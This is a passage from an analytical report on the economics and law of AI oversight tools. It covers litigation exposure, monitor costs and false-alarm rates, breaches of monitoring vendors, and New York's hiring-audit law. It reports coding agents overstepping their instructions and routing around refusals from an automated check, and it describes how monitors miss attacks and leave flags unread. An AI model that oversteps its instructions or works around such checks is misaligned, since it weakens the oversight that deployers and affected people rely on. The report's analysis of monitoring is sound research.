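OpenAI and Anthropic develop the most advanced models and have had widely reported incidents, so the demands are weak evidence of the risk to a bank or a retailer. A cautious lawyer can still cite them as a recent example of a government agency asking for safety records. Going without a monitoring tool would protect a company only partly, since an agency can also ask for emails, complaints and ordinary software logs.

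### Putting a price on the exposure

The example deployer in the adoption condition had a legal exposure, E, of $50,000 a year. One way to reach that figure is to assume a 5% yearly chance of a lawsuit in which the records add $1 million to what the deployer pays:

E = 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

This assumes that the records always hurt. They can also help. If a customer claims that the bank's assistant promised a fixed rate, the log may show that it didn't. If the assistant did go wrong, the log may show that staff noticed within ten minutes and switched it off. Suppose the records lower the payout by $1 million in 40% of suits and raise it by $1 million in the other 60%. Then

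E = 0.05 × (0.6 × $1,000,000 − 0.4 × $1,000,000) = $10,000

With q at 0.6, the example deployer gains $30,000 by adopting the tool, rather than losing $10,000 as before. The next table varies how often the records hurt the deployer.

| Suits in which records hurt | Suits in which they help | E | Deployer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| 90% | 10% | $40,000 | $0 |
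| 60% | 40% | $10,000 | +$30,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $0 | +$40,000 |

For this deployer, the records need to help in only slightly more than one suit in ten. Nobody appears to have measured how often they do. Some of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed saw value in a written record, and commissioned reports when the client's security had been good or when a regulator would want to see that the company had responded properly. One thought that a judge would see a missing report as an obvious attempt to hide information.

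These lawyers could wait to see how the facts looked before deciding whether to write anything. A tool that records every action removes that choice, which hurts a company that expects its conduct to look bad. But it also makes a favourable record more convincing, because the other side cannot easily claim that the company made it up afterwards. A tamper-evident record is therefore most useful to a company that expects its conduct to look good.

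Because E is an average, it can also obscure the risk that worries a lawyer most, a rare but very large loss. A 0.5% chance of an extra $10 million gives the same E as a 5% chance of an extra $1 million, but the larger sum might bankrupt a small company. Managers may also blame a lawyer for a damaging document more readily than they credit one for preventing an accident. Both concerns would lead some deployers to treat E as higher than calculated.

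### When failing to monitor is negligent

A company that avoids keeping monitoring records can still be liable, because a court can find it negligent for failing to monitor. The classic US case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. Two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

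Company directors can face a similar claim. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. By the same logic, the directors of a company whose main product is an AI agent would risk a similar lawsuit if they had no way to learn of serious failures.

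This is a good reply to a lawyer who advises against all monitoring, but it helps small safety projects less. The radios in *The T.J. Hooper* were cheap and reliable, and a court is less likely to blame a deployer for passing over an unproven tool from an unknown developer. The duty of care gives companies a reason to monitor their AI systems, but they could meet it with a large supplier's monitor or with private logs, so it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to let outsiders check the results.

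### Where the law differs outside the United States

American discovery is unusually broad. In Germany and many other civil-law countries, a party generally has to identify the specific document it wants and has fewer ways to force an opponent to produce it. An internal AI log is therefore less likely to surface in a private lawsuit there, although regulators can still ask for it. Involving lawyers may also do less to keep such records confidential. In EU competition investigations, for example, companies cannot claim privilege for advice from in-house lawyers.

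England and Australia have broader disclosure, and a company that wants to withhold an investigation report must show that the report's dominant purpose was to get legal advice or prepare for litigation. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), Britain's highest court ordered the railway to disclose an internal report on a fatal collision because preventing future accidents had been as important a purpose as preparing for litigation. In 2024, an Australian appeals court applied the same test and refused to protect a Deloitte report on a data breach at the telecoms company Optus.

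EU law is also making it riskier to withhold evidence. New product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, let courts order manufacturers, including software makers, to disclose relevant evidence. If a manufacturer refuses, the court can presume the product was defective. Some EU deployers will have less choice about keeping records, because logging duties for high-risk AI systems start in December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery.

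### Safe harbours and audit privileges

Lawmakers could reduce E directly by creating a safe harbour, which limits the liability of a company that takes specified precautions. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. A company whose security programme follows a recognised standard can use that as a defence when people sue it over a data breach. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, originally proposed a similar defence for AI developers with certification from an approved private body.

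An audit privilege instead keeps a company's self-examination out of court. Schwarcz and colleagues propose one that would cover a company's response to a cyberattack and would still apply if the company shared its findings with insurers or regulators. In return, companies would have to disclose standard technical evidence about the breach. They exclude security work done before an attack, because they found little sign that legal fears were discouraging that work and didn't want to deprive injured people of evidence.

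Milch (2021), in *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, proposes treating breach investigations the way a 2005 US law treats hospitals' analyses of their mistakes. Hospitals can keep these analyses confidential if they share them with a patient safety organisation, while the original medical records stay open to discovery. Milch argues that companies need more than a promise that sharing information won't forfeit an existing privilege, since a federal scheme with that promise had only nine non-federal participants sharing information after two years.

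If lawmakers extended either proposal to AI, it would protect the analysis of an incident but not the raw log. That would help tools for studying what went wrong, such as Docent, more than VERITAS, whose main product is the log. Protecting logs too would reduce the deployer's legal risk further, but it would stop the bank's customer from using the best evidence of what the assistant did.

Such protections have existed longest in environmental law. Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 US states passed laws that keep companies' voluntary environmental audits out of court, reduce penalties for violations they report, or both. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the federal Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations, but it chose not to create a privilege for their audits.

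*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the federal policy with those found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to involve paperwork than pollution. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution, and also if they had recently faced inspection or other enforcement. Both studies measured what companies told the regulator, not how much they monitored. They suggest that legal protection would lead some deployers to share more of what they find, especially if a regulator was already checking on them, but that the most serious problems might stay private.

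## The view that the tools cost deployers more than they return

An engineering manager with nothing to hide and no fear of lawsuits may still turn down an oversight tool because it costs more than it saves. Harmful actions are rare, so most of what a monitor flags is harmless, but someone still has to review it. Installing the tool also takes engineers away from work that customers pay for. In the adoption condition, installation is the integration cost K and review is the running cost R, which together come to $160,000 in the example deployer's first year.

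*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Uber built for its employees' AI agents and had run for more than ten months. It covered over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, which gives an idea of the work involved. A deployer that bought such a tool instead of building it would still face many of the same costs.

### What a deployer pays for

The first cost is connecting the tool to the agents. Uber's engineers wrote software that reads the session files of three coding assistants and reconstructs what the employee asked for, how the agent reasoned and what it did. They also considered a gateway that all traffic between agents, models and tools would pass through. It would have been easier to build, but would have required changes to the agent software and missed much of the context. At $60 an hour, the example deployer's K of $60,000 pays for 1,000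 hours of engineering, about half a working year.

Checks can also slow the agents down. Writing a log entry takes microseconds, but judging whether an action is permitted takes longer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking the task, the permissions and the origin of the instructions may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and each check takes 200 milliseconds, the checks add 20 seconds to the job.

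Monitors that use a language model are slower still. In tests, Uber's monitor took an average of 18.5 seconds to assess a task. To avoid holding up its agents, the company collected their records once an hour and checked them afterwards. But a leaked password or access key had often left the company by the time the monitor found it. The team therefore added a simple filter that scans employees' requests for such secrets and blocks them before they reach the agent.

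The computing cost of running a monitor varies widely. On Uber's own benchmark, where a task averaged 28.5 tool calls, Uber's monitor cost 2.4 cents per task. At that price, a deployer whose agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a month would pay about $10,000 a year. LlamaFirewall, which Meta distributes free with PurpleLlama, cost 45.9 cents per task on the same benchmark, or about $193,000 a year for the same deployer. On a second benchmark, both monitors cost 1.2 cents per task. Even if the software is free, a deployer would have to test a monitor on its own agents to know what running it would cost.

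Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed its monitor before the company switched it on. The monitor collects employees' requests and the agents' reasoning, and the company keeps these records for 13 months. An outside supplier would face the same reviews, plus questions about its own security and whether it will stay in business. Such a review takes about as much effort for a $5,000 contract as for a $500,000 one, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of a small purchase.

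Integrating a monitor may not be a one-time expense for a deployer, because the monitor needs upkeep. AI companies release new models every few months, and a monitor that works well with one model may misjudge the next. Uber keeps its monitor on fixed versions of its models and instructions, and reruns two benchmarks before changing either.

### How false alarms add up

The largest running cost may be the time staff spend on alerts. Suppose a deployer's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.25% of the rest:

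Real alerts = 0.90 × 100 = 90

False alarms = 0.0025 × 999,900 ≈ 2,500

That makes about 2,590 alerts a month, of which only 3.5% are real, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99.75% of harmless actions. At three minutes each, the alerts take staff about 130 hours a month to review. At $60 an hour, this costs about $93,000 a year, nearly all of the example deployer's R of $100,000.

The next table varies the false-alarm rate and keeps the rest of the example the same, with q (the deployer's estimate of the chance that the tool works) at 0.6.

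| False-alarm rate | Alerts a month | Share that are real | Yearly review cost | Deployer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | $7,000 | +$76,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8.3% | $39,000 | +$44,000 |
| 0.25% | 2,590 | 3.5% | $93,000 | −$10,000 |
| 0.4% | 4,090 | 2.2% | $147,000 | −$64,000 |
| 1% | 10,090 | 0.9% | $363,000 | −$280,000 |
| 8.5% | 85,080 | 0.1% | $3.1 million | −$3.0 million |

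The deployer breaks even at a rate of about 0.22%. The share of harmful actions that the monitor catches hardly affects the review cost, because a monitor that caught all 100 would raise only ten more alerts.

Published rates fall on both sides of that line. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an automated check that its coding agent runs before risky actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, a fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of whatever the first had flagged cut this to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the second check raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

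If staff reviewed every alert, even the 0.4% rate would cost the example deployer $147,000 a year. Anthropic avoids most of this work by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The cost of a false alarm therefore depends heavily on whether a person or the agent handles it.

Analysts at Uber review the alerts, and they judged 34% of them real and 49% false. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security staff testing its defences. The 34% is far higher than the 3.5% in the example, partly because Uber set the monitor to avoid false alarms even though it would miss more attacks. On Uber's benchmark, the monitor raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks but missed 14 of 42 attacks. In real use, there were still more alerts about leaked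 passwords and keys than staff could review by hand.

LlamaFirewall and two other monitors that Li and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 30 and 40 of the same 260 harmless tasks. Uber's team designed that benchmark, which may have favoured its own tool. On the public benchmark, Uber's monitor wrongly flagged three of 55 harmless tasks, the same number as one of its rivals.

A manager who wants to do this calculation for a particular tool will often lack the most important number, which is how often the tool blocks legitimate work. Without it, a tool that blocked everything would look perfect, because it would stop every attack. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on controlling what agents may do, and observe that studies almost always leave this number out.

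### The tool as a way in for attackers

An oversight tool often handles a company's most sensitive material, including customers' messages, internal documents and the keys that software uses to access the company's accounts. Anyone who breaks into the tool may get all of it.

This happened in May 2026 to Braintrust, a company whose software evaluates and monitors AI systems. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, hackers got into one of its cloud accounts and compromised keys that customers used to connect to AI models. Braintrust told its customers the next day to replace the keys. Rescana's *Braintrust AWS Data Breach Prompts Urgent API Key Rotation* reported one confirmed victim and three other customers with suspicious jumps in AI use.

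A larger case involved LiteLLM, a free gateway that developers use to connect their software to AI models. In March 2026, attackers published altered versions of it that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. The theft may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations (Ofonagoro, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*). The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software (TechInformed, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*).

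One of the victims was Mercor, a $10 billion start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor (2026) says the attack affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The company hired outside investigators, notified the people affected and offered them identity protection. It also says all the leading AI labs have since given it more work, so the breach doesn't seem to have lost it those customers.

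Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the altered version was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Many of the downloads may have been automated reinstallations. Someone was trying stolen credentials within hours of the attack, but no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

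A deployer can avoid a breach like Braintrust's by running the tool on its own machines, so that the supplier never holds its keys. That would not have helped LiteLLM's users, who installed the altered software themselves. To use invented figures, a new tool that brought a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million breach would add $10,000 a year to R and double the example deployer's loss. The Braintrust and LiteLLM cases don't show that oversight tools are riskier than other software, but they give a security team good reason to ask what a tool offers in return for its access.

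### Who pays and who gains

Suppose a working monitor on the bank's mortgage assistant would prevent $1 million of losses a year, $400,000 for the bank and $600,000 for its customers. With q at 0.6, the expected benefit is $600,000 and the costs are $250,000, so the bank and its customers together would be $350,000 better off. But the bank pays all the costs and receives only $240,000 of the expected benefit, so it would lose $10,000. A manager could turn the tool down on these figures without being careless or hostile to oversight.

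Surapani and colleagues see a similar split in systems for controlling agents. The companies that run the services agents use, such as payment systems, would have to check each agent's authority, but most of the benefit would go to people and companies further up the chain who want to be able to hold someone accountable. According to the review, the same kind of split slowed adoption of email authentication, in which a company signs its outgoing messages and publishes rules that help other mail systems reject forgeries. The sender has to set this up, but it protects the recipients from fraud.

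The parallel is helpful but inexact. Forged emails also damage the reputation of the company they imitate, so companies that send email had some reason of their own to act, just as a bank has some reason to stop its assistant giving bad advice. Surapani and colleagues say they don't analyse incentives in depth, so their explanation is plausible but not based on measurement.

People who hold this view also say the tools can make work harder for individual engineers. If the approved way of running an agent is harder than the unapproved way, developers will bypass it. A company could then pay for a monitor that doesn't cover some of its agents.

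### What practitioners say holds them back

Three small studies from 2026 asked practitioners about obstacles to using AI at work. None asked about AI oversight tools, so they offer only indirect evidence on the cost argument.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied 12 companies that mostly used AI assistants rather than agents, and found that human review was a bottleneck. All four companies that gave agents limited tasks had a person verify the results, and one company in a safety-regulated industry used two people for each code review. Two participants said that for some complex tasks they could write the code themselves faster than they could check the AI's version line by line. Confidentiality rules also kept some companies from sending data to outside AI services, and the same rules would presumably apply to an oversight tool that runs on its supplier's computers.

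For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held group discussions with ten senior experts at four companies that write software for machines and electronics. This software must behave predictably, and there must be a clear record of how engineers produced each piece of code. AI makes both harder because its output can change from one run or model version to the next. The experts wanted engineers to keep control and check the AI's output.

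*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) is the study closest to oversight. The researchers interviewed six people and surveyed 14 at banks and consultancies about AI that helps track cyberattackers. Eight of the 14 said they seldom used it because they worried about interpreting and vouching for its output. Some institutions had bought licences without fitting the software into their daily work. The researchers also found that institutions did little to monitor the AI models themselves, but the study doesn't establish whether cost was the reason.

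In all three studies, people still had to check the AI's work. A monitor that adds 130 hours of alerts a month would take time from people who are already a bottleneck. The same finding suggests that deployers might pay for a tool that reduced checking.

### How deployers can lower the cost

The calculation above assumes that staff read every alert. Reading a random tenth of them would cut the yearly review cost from $93,000 to about $9,000, but staff would then see only nine of the 90 real alerts each month. If the benefit fell in proportion, the example deployer would lose about $142,000 a year, because it would still pay all the other costs. Random sampling works better for failures that recur, since nine examples of the same fault may be enough for engineers to find and fix it.

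Ranking the alerts before staff read them is more promising. If software sorted them by severity and the top fifth contained 80% of the real ones, staff could read only that fifth. They would read 518 alerts a month and see 72 of the 90 real ones, at a cost of about $19,000 a year. The deployer's $10,000 loss would become a gain of about $17,000.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of sorting is feasible. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports that ranking findings by severity substantially reduced the amount of human review. Companies that monitor ordinary computer systems have also greatly reduced their alerts. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a gaming platform that cut its alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. *Bian Que* (2026) reports that after a company introduced a new system, its alerts fell by three-quarters and the share that needed no action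 fell from 80% to 15%. But both companies needed a second layer of software to manage the alerts from the first, and ordinary computer faults may be easier to sort than an agent's misjudgements.

The largest AI developers already filter out most of what their monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. After automated filtering, people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, present this as a warning about how little human oversight remains. Unread flags would also add to a deployer's legal exposure.

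Tools can also pay for themselves by helping engineers fix faults. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* argues that most failures in newly deployed agents come from faults in how the parts fit together rather than from mistakes on individual tasks. Engineers have to find those faults anyway, so a monitor that points to them saves time even if it never catches a dangerous action. This raises B in the adoption condition.

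A good monitor may even let a deployer give its agents more work. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve risky actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, often apparently without reading them. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped clearly dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many manual approvals provide little protection.

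The savings could easily make a monitor worth its cost. If the example deployer's staff approve 10,000 actions a month and spend ten seconds on each, the approvals take about 333 hours a year and cost $20,000. A monitor that replaced them would turn the deployer's $10,000 loss into a $10,000 gain.

Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes for review. This is weaker evidence, because the most enthusiastic users may have been the first to switch it on, and additional code is not always useful. But customers' own accounts also suggest a benefit. The self-driving company Nuro uses the feature to run research agents overnight. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, the manager in charge described the earlier upkeep of permissions as tedious.

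These customers had almost no integration cost because the check came as part of a product they already used. A small project's tool would have to offer enough extra benefit to cover the cost of integrating it. The savings also come from a monitor that can replace a person's approval, which a record-keeping tool like VERITAS does not do. VERITAS would avoid most of the cost of alerts, and its records could help engineers trace a fault, though the firm's own private log could do that too.

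## The view that deployers gain by avoiding independent scrutiny

More suspicious observers think deployers are happy to monitor their AI systems as long as they control the findings. A company with a private monitor learns about its problems and decides who else hears about them. It loses that control under independent scrutiny.

In the adoption condition, this loss of control is the disclosure cost V. The example deployer's V of $40,000 a year comes from a 4% chance of losing a $1 million contract over a published finding:

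V = 0.04 × $1,000,000 = $40,000

With q at 0.6, this cost alone turns a $30,000 gain into a $10,000 loss, so the deployer would buy a private version of the tool and reject an open one, even if both worked equally well. Publication can also win business, and a 1% chance of gaining a $1 million contract from a good published record would offset that loss. The 4% is invented, so the case for this view rests on economic theory and on how companies have behaved when a law required them to publish.

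### When buyers read silence as bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that silence should not help a company with something to hide. Suppose each firm's AI system has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each firm knows its own. A firm can publish its quality for free but cannot lie about it, and buyers value a system at the quality they expect.

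If no firm published, buyers would value every system at the average, 0.5. Every firm with a system above 0.5 would then do better by publishing. The remaining systems would average 0.25, so firms with systems above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst firm had no reason to publish.

The argument holds only if buyers know that every firm has a result it could publish. But customers of an AI deployer usually can't tell whether anyone has tested its system. In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed that some firms can then withhold bad results, because buyers can't distinguish them from firms that have no results.

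Suppose an outsider has privately tested a share p of firms, and the rest don't know their own quality. A tested firm publishes if its result is higher than s, the value buyers put on a silent firm. The silent firms are then the untested ones, which average 0.5, and the tested ones with results below s, which average s/2. Buyers value silence at the average of the two groups:

s = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × s × s/2] / [(1 − p) + p × s]

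If p is 0.1, s is 0.487. A firm with a terrible result loses almost nothing by withholding it, because buyers assume the firm is probably untested.

An untested firm that commits in advance to publishing whatever a tester finds has an expected value of 0.5, which is 0.013 more than the value of staying silent (s = 0.487). If it has the test done privately instead, it can publish a result above 0.487 and hide anything lower. Its expected value is then (1 + s²)/2, or 0.619, a gain of 0.132 over silence and about ten times the gain from the public test.

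| Share of firms tested | Value of a silent firm | Gain from a private test | Gain from a public test | Private gain ÷ public gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.499 | 0.126 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.487 | 0.132 | 0.013 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.414 | 0.172 | 0.086 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.240 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 1.1 |

The ratio in the last column equals one divided by the share tested. As long as few firms have been tested, agreeing to a public test brings almost no reward, so few firms agree and the reward stays low.

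Small costs are enough to keep public testing rare. Suppose a full point of quality is worth $1 million a year in sales. When a tenth of firms have had a public test, taking one gains a firm about $13,000. A firm would therefore decline a public test that cost $20,000, though it would pay that much for a private one. It might decline the public test even if it had nothing to hide and didn't know its own quality. If half of all firms had been tested, the public test would gain it $86,000 and be worth the $20,000.

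The model leaves out the benefit a firm gets from finding and fixing faults through testing. Public and private tests both bring this benefit, so including it would make public tests more attractive than they appear in the table, but private tests would keep their advantage.

### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence of how companies respond to compulsory scrutiny comes from hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has covered automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

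The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum of its own, so under it an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure. Applicants were supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with biased software, which would push employers towards fairer tools.

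In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found only 18 audits and 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues, 2024). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of work. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

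Gerchick and colleagues searched far longer, for hundreds of hours over about 18 months, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though not all such software falls under the law. The audits are supposed to be annual, but the researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

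### What a missing audit can mean

The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an investigator finds no audit but can't tell whether the law required one. The employer may not use hiring software, or may use software that it believes the law doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where it is hard to find, or may have had an audit done and decided to hide the result.

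Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language. If the company says it gives a couple of other factors equal weight, it needs no audit. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would have to publish anything. Of the 26 employers that answered the Cornell team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

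This makes the compliance rate impossible to calculate. If a quarter of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used tools that the law covers, about 67 owed an audit, and the 14 audits the students found would mean that 21% complied. If only 6% used such tools, about 16 owed an audit and 88% complied.

Null compliance is close to the situation Dye described. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell an employer with no hiring software from one hiding a bad result, so the second employer loses little by staying silent. Honest employers also gain little by publishing. An ordinary applicant would probably have more trouble finding an audit than the students, who clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without finding what they were looking for. Only 31% of the documents the students thought might be audits were audits.

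### Signs that employers withhold bad results

Auditors have provided the most direct evidence of concealment. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the new law, most of them providers of audits or related services. Wright and colleagues, who worked with the same team, report that several audit providers described clients who paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

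These clients had paid for the audit and received the results, so neither its cost nor doubts about whether it would work can explain the decision. They presumably worried about what others would do with the results. But the interviews don't show how many clients did this, and some may have stopped using the software instead.

Another employer posted an audit and later took it down. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer didn't reply to the researchers, and it too may have stopped using the tool in New York.

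The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. This pattern would appear if employers published good results and hid bad ones.

In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to count it in the 53%. Many employers and software vendors still published numbers that a lawyer could use against them, so concealment can be only part of the explanation.

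A company can also avoid bad results by never looking for them, which Wright and colleagues call deliberate ignorance. An employer that doesn't measure bias has no damaging figure to publish or hide. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients who collected no data on ethnicity or gender because it was "sensitive", and then claimed that this made bias impossible. Those clients may have misunderstood how bias arises, since software can disadvantage a group without any record of who belongs to it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has made this mistake or is avoiding the data on purpose.

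Companies also tried to weaken the law before it took effect. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules and found that software vendors wanted narrower definitions and more control over the audits. One hiring platform suggested replacing the independent auditor with an internal team. This fits the view that companies will accept checks if they can run them themselves. However, cost could also explain the lobbying, since businesses oppose many rules that would cost them money and an internal team would have been cheaper.

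Hiding an audit can be cheaper than publishing it, even when hiding it breaks the law. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although it is unclear whether the city would count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. But the settlement they give as an example, over software that rejected older applicants, cost a tutoring company $365,000, which is less than the maximum fine for a year.

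The argument still holds if the fine is unlikely enough. Suppose publishing a bad ratio raises the yearly chance of a $365,000 settlement by two percentage points, which adds an expected cost of $7,300. Hiding the audit is then cheaper if the chance of a full year's fine is below about 1.3%.

The risk of a lawsuit belongs under E, the deployer's legal exposure, not V. Publishing a bias audit increases both terms because the audit uses the same ratio that a discrimination lawyer would. The studies can't separate employers that feared a lawsuit from those that feared embarrassment, so the same evidence partly supports the view that records create legal liability.

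### How the city enforced the law

For the first two years, the chance of a fine seems to have been very low. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published.

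The state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The shortage of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

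The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 were on researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so employers that had published nothing avoided this review, which gave employers another reason not to publish.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but they also give the department's side. They report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about.

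Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. The law firm tells companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to assume that quiet enforcement means low risk.

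DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, so they can fix any gaps before those gaps become a liability. This is sensible advice for a client and a clear example of the preference for private findings, because the employer learns what is wrong with its audit without the public finding out.

Researchers have proposed changes that would make a missing audit more informative. Wright and colleagues would define coverage by what the software does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. They also want all audits in one public repository, as do Gerchick and colleagues. Applicants could then find audits easily, but they could treat a missing one as bad news only if they knew the employer used covered software.

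### Why an honest deployer might refuse

A deployer can have good reasons to keep outsiders away from its systems. Employers usually rent hiring software, so the vendor often holds the data an auditor needs. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing this data because doing so would expose proprietary systems or sensitive information, and that confidentiality agreements were also an obstacle. The bank with the mortgage assistant would have similar concerns, since its logs contain customers' incomes and debts. Auditors sometimes address such concerns with a controlled connection that gives them only the data they need.

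The quality of the auditor is another concern. New York doesn't license these auditors or require any particular training. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had another department act as the "independent" auditor. One interviewee said that a dishonest auditor could easily select data that gave excellent results.

Some published audits are close to meaningless. Gerchick and colleagues found one that used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores. Random scores favour no group on average, so they tend to produce good ratios however biased the real tool is. An employer that paid for a careful audit could look worse than a rival whose audit used random scores.

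Missing data can also make a result unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but another 20 applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women, the true ratio would be 0.75 if the tool passed none of them and 1.08 if it passed them all.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. But the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

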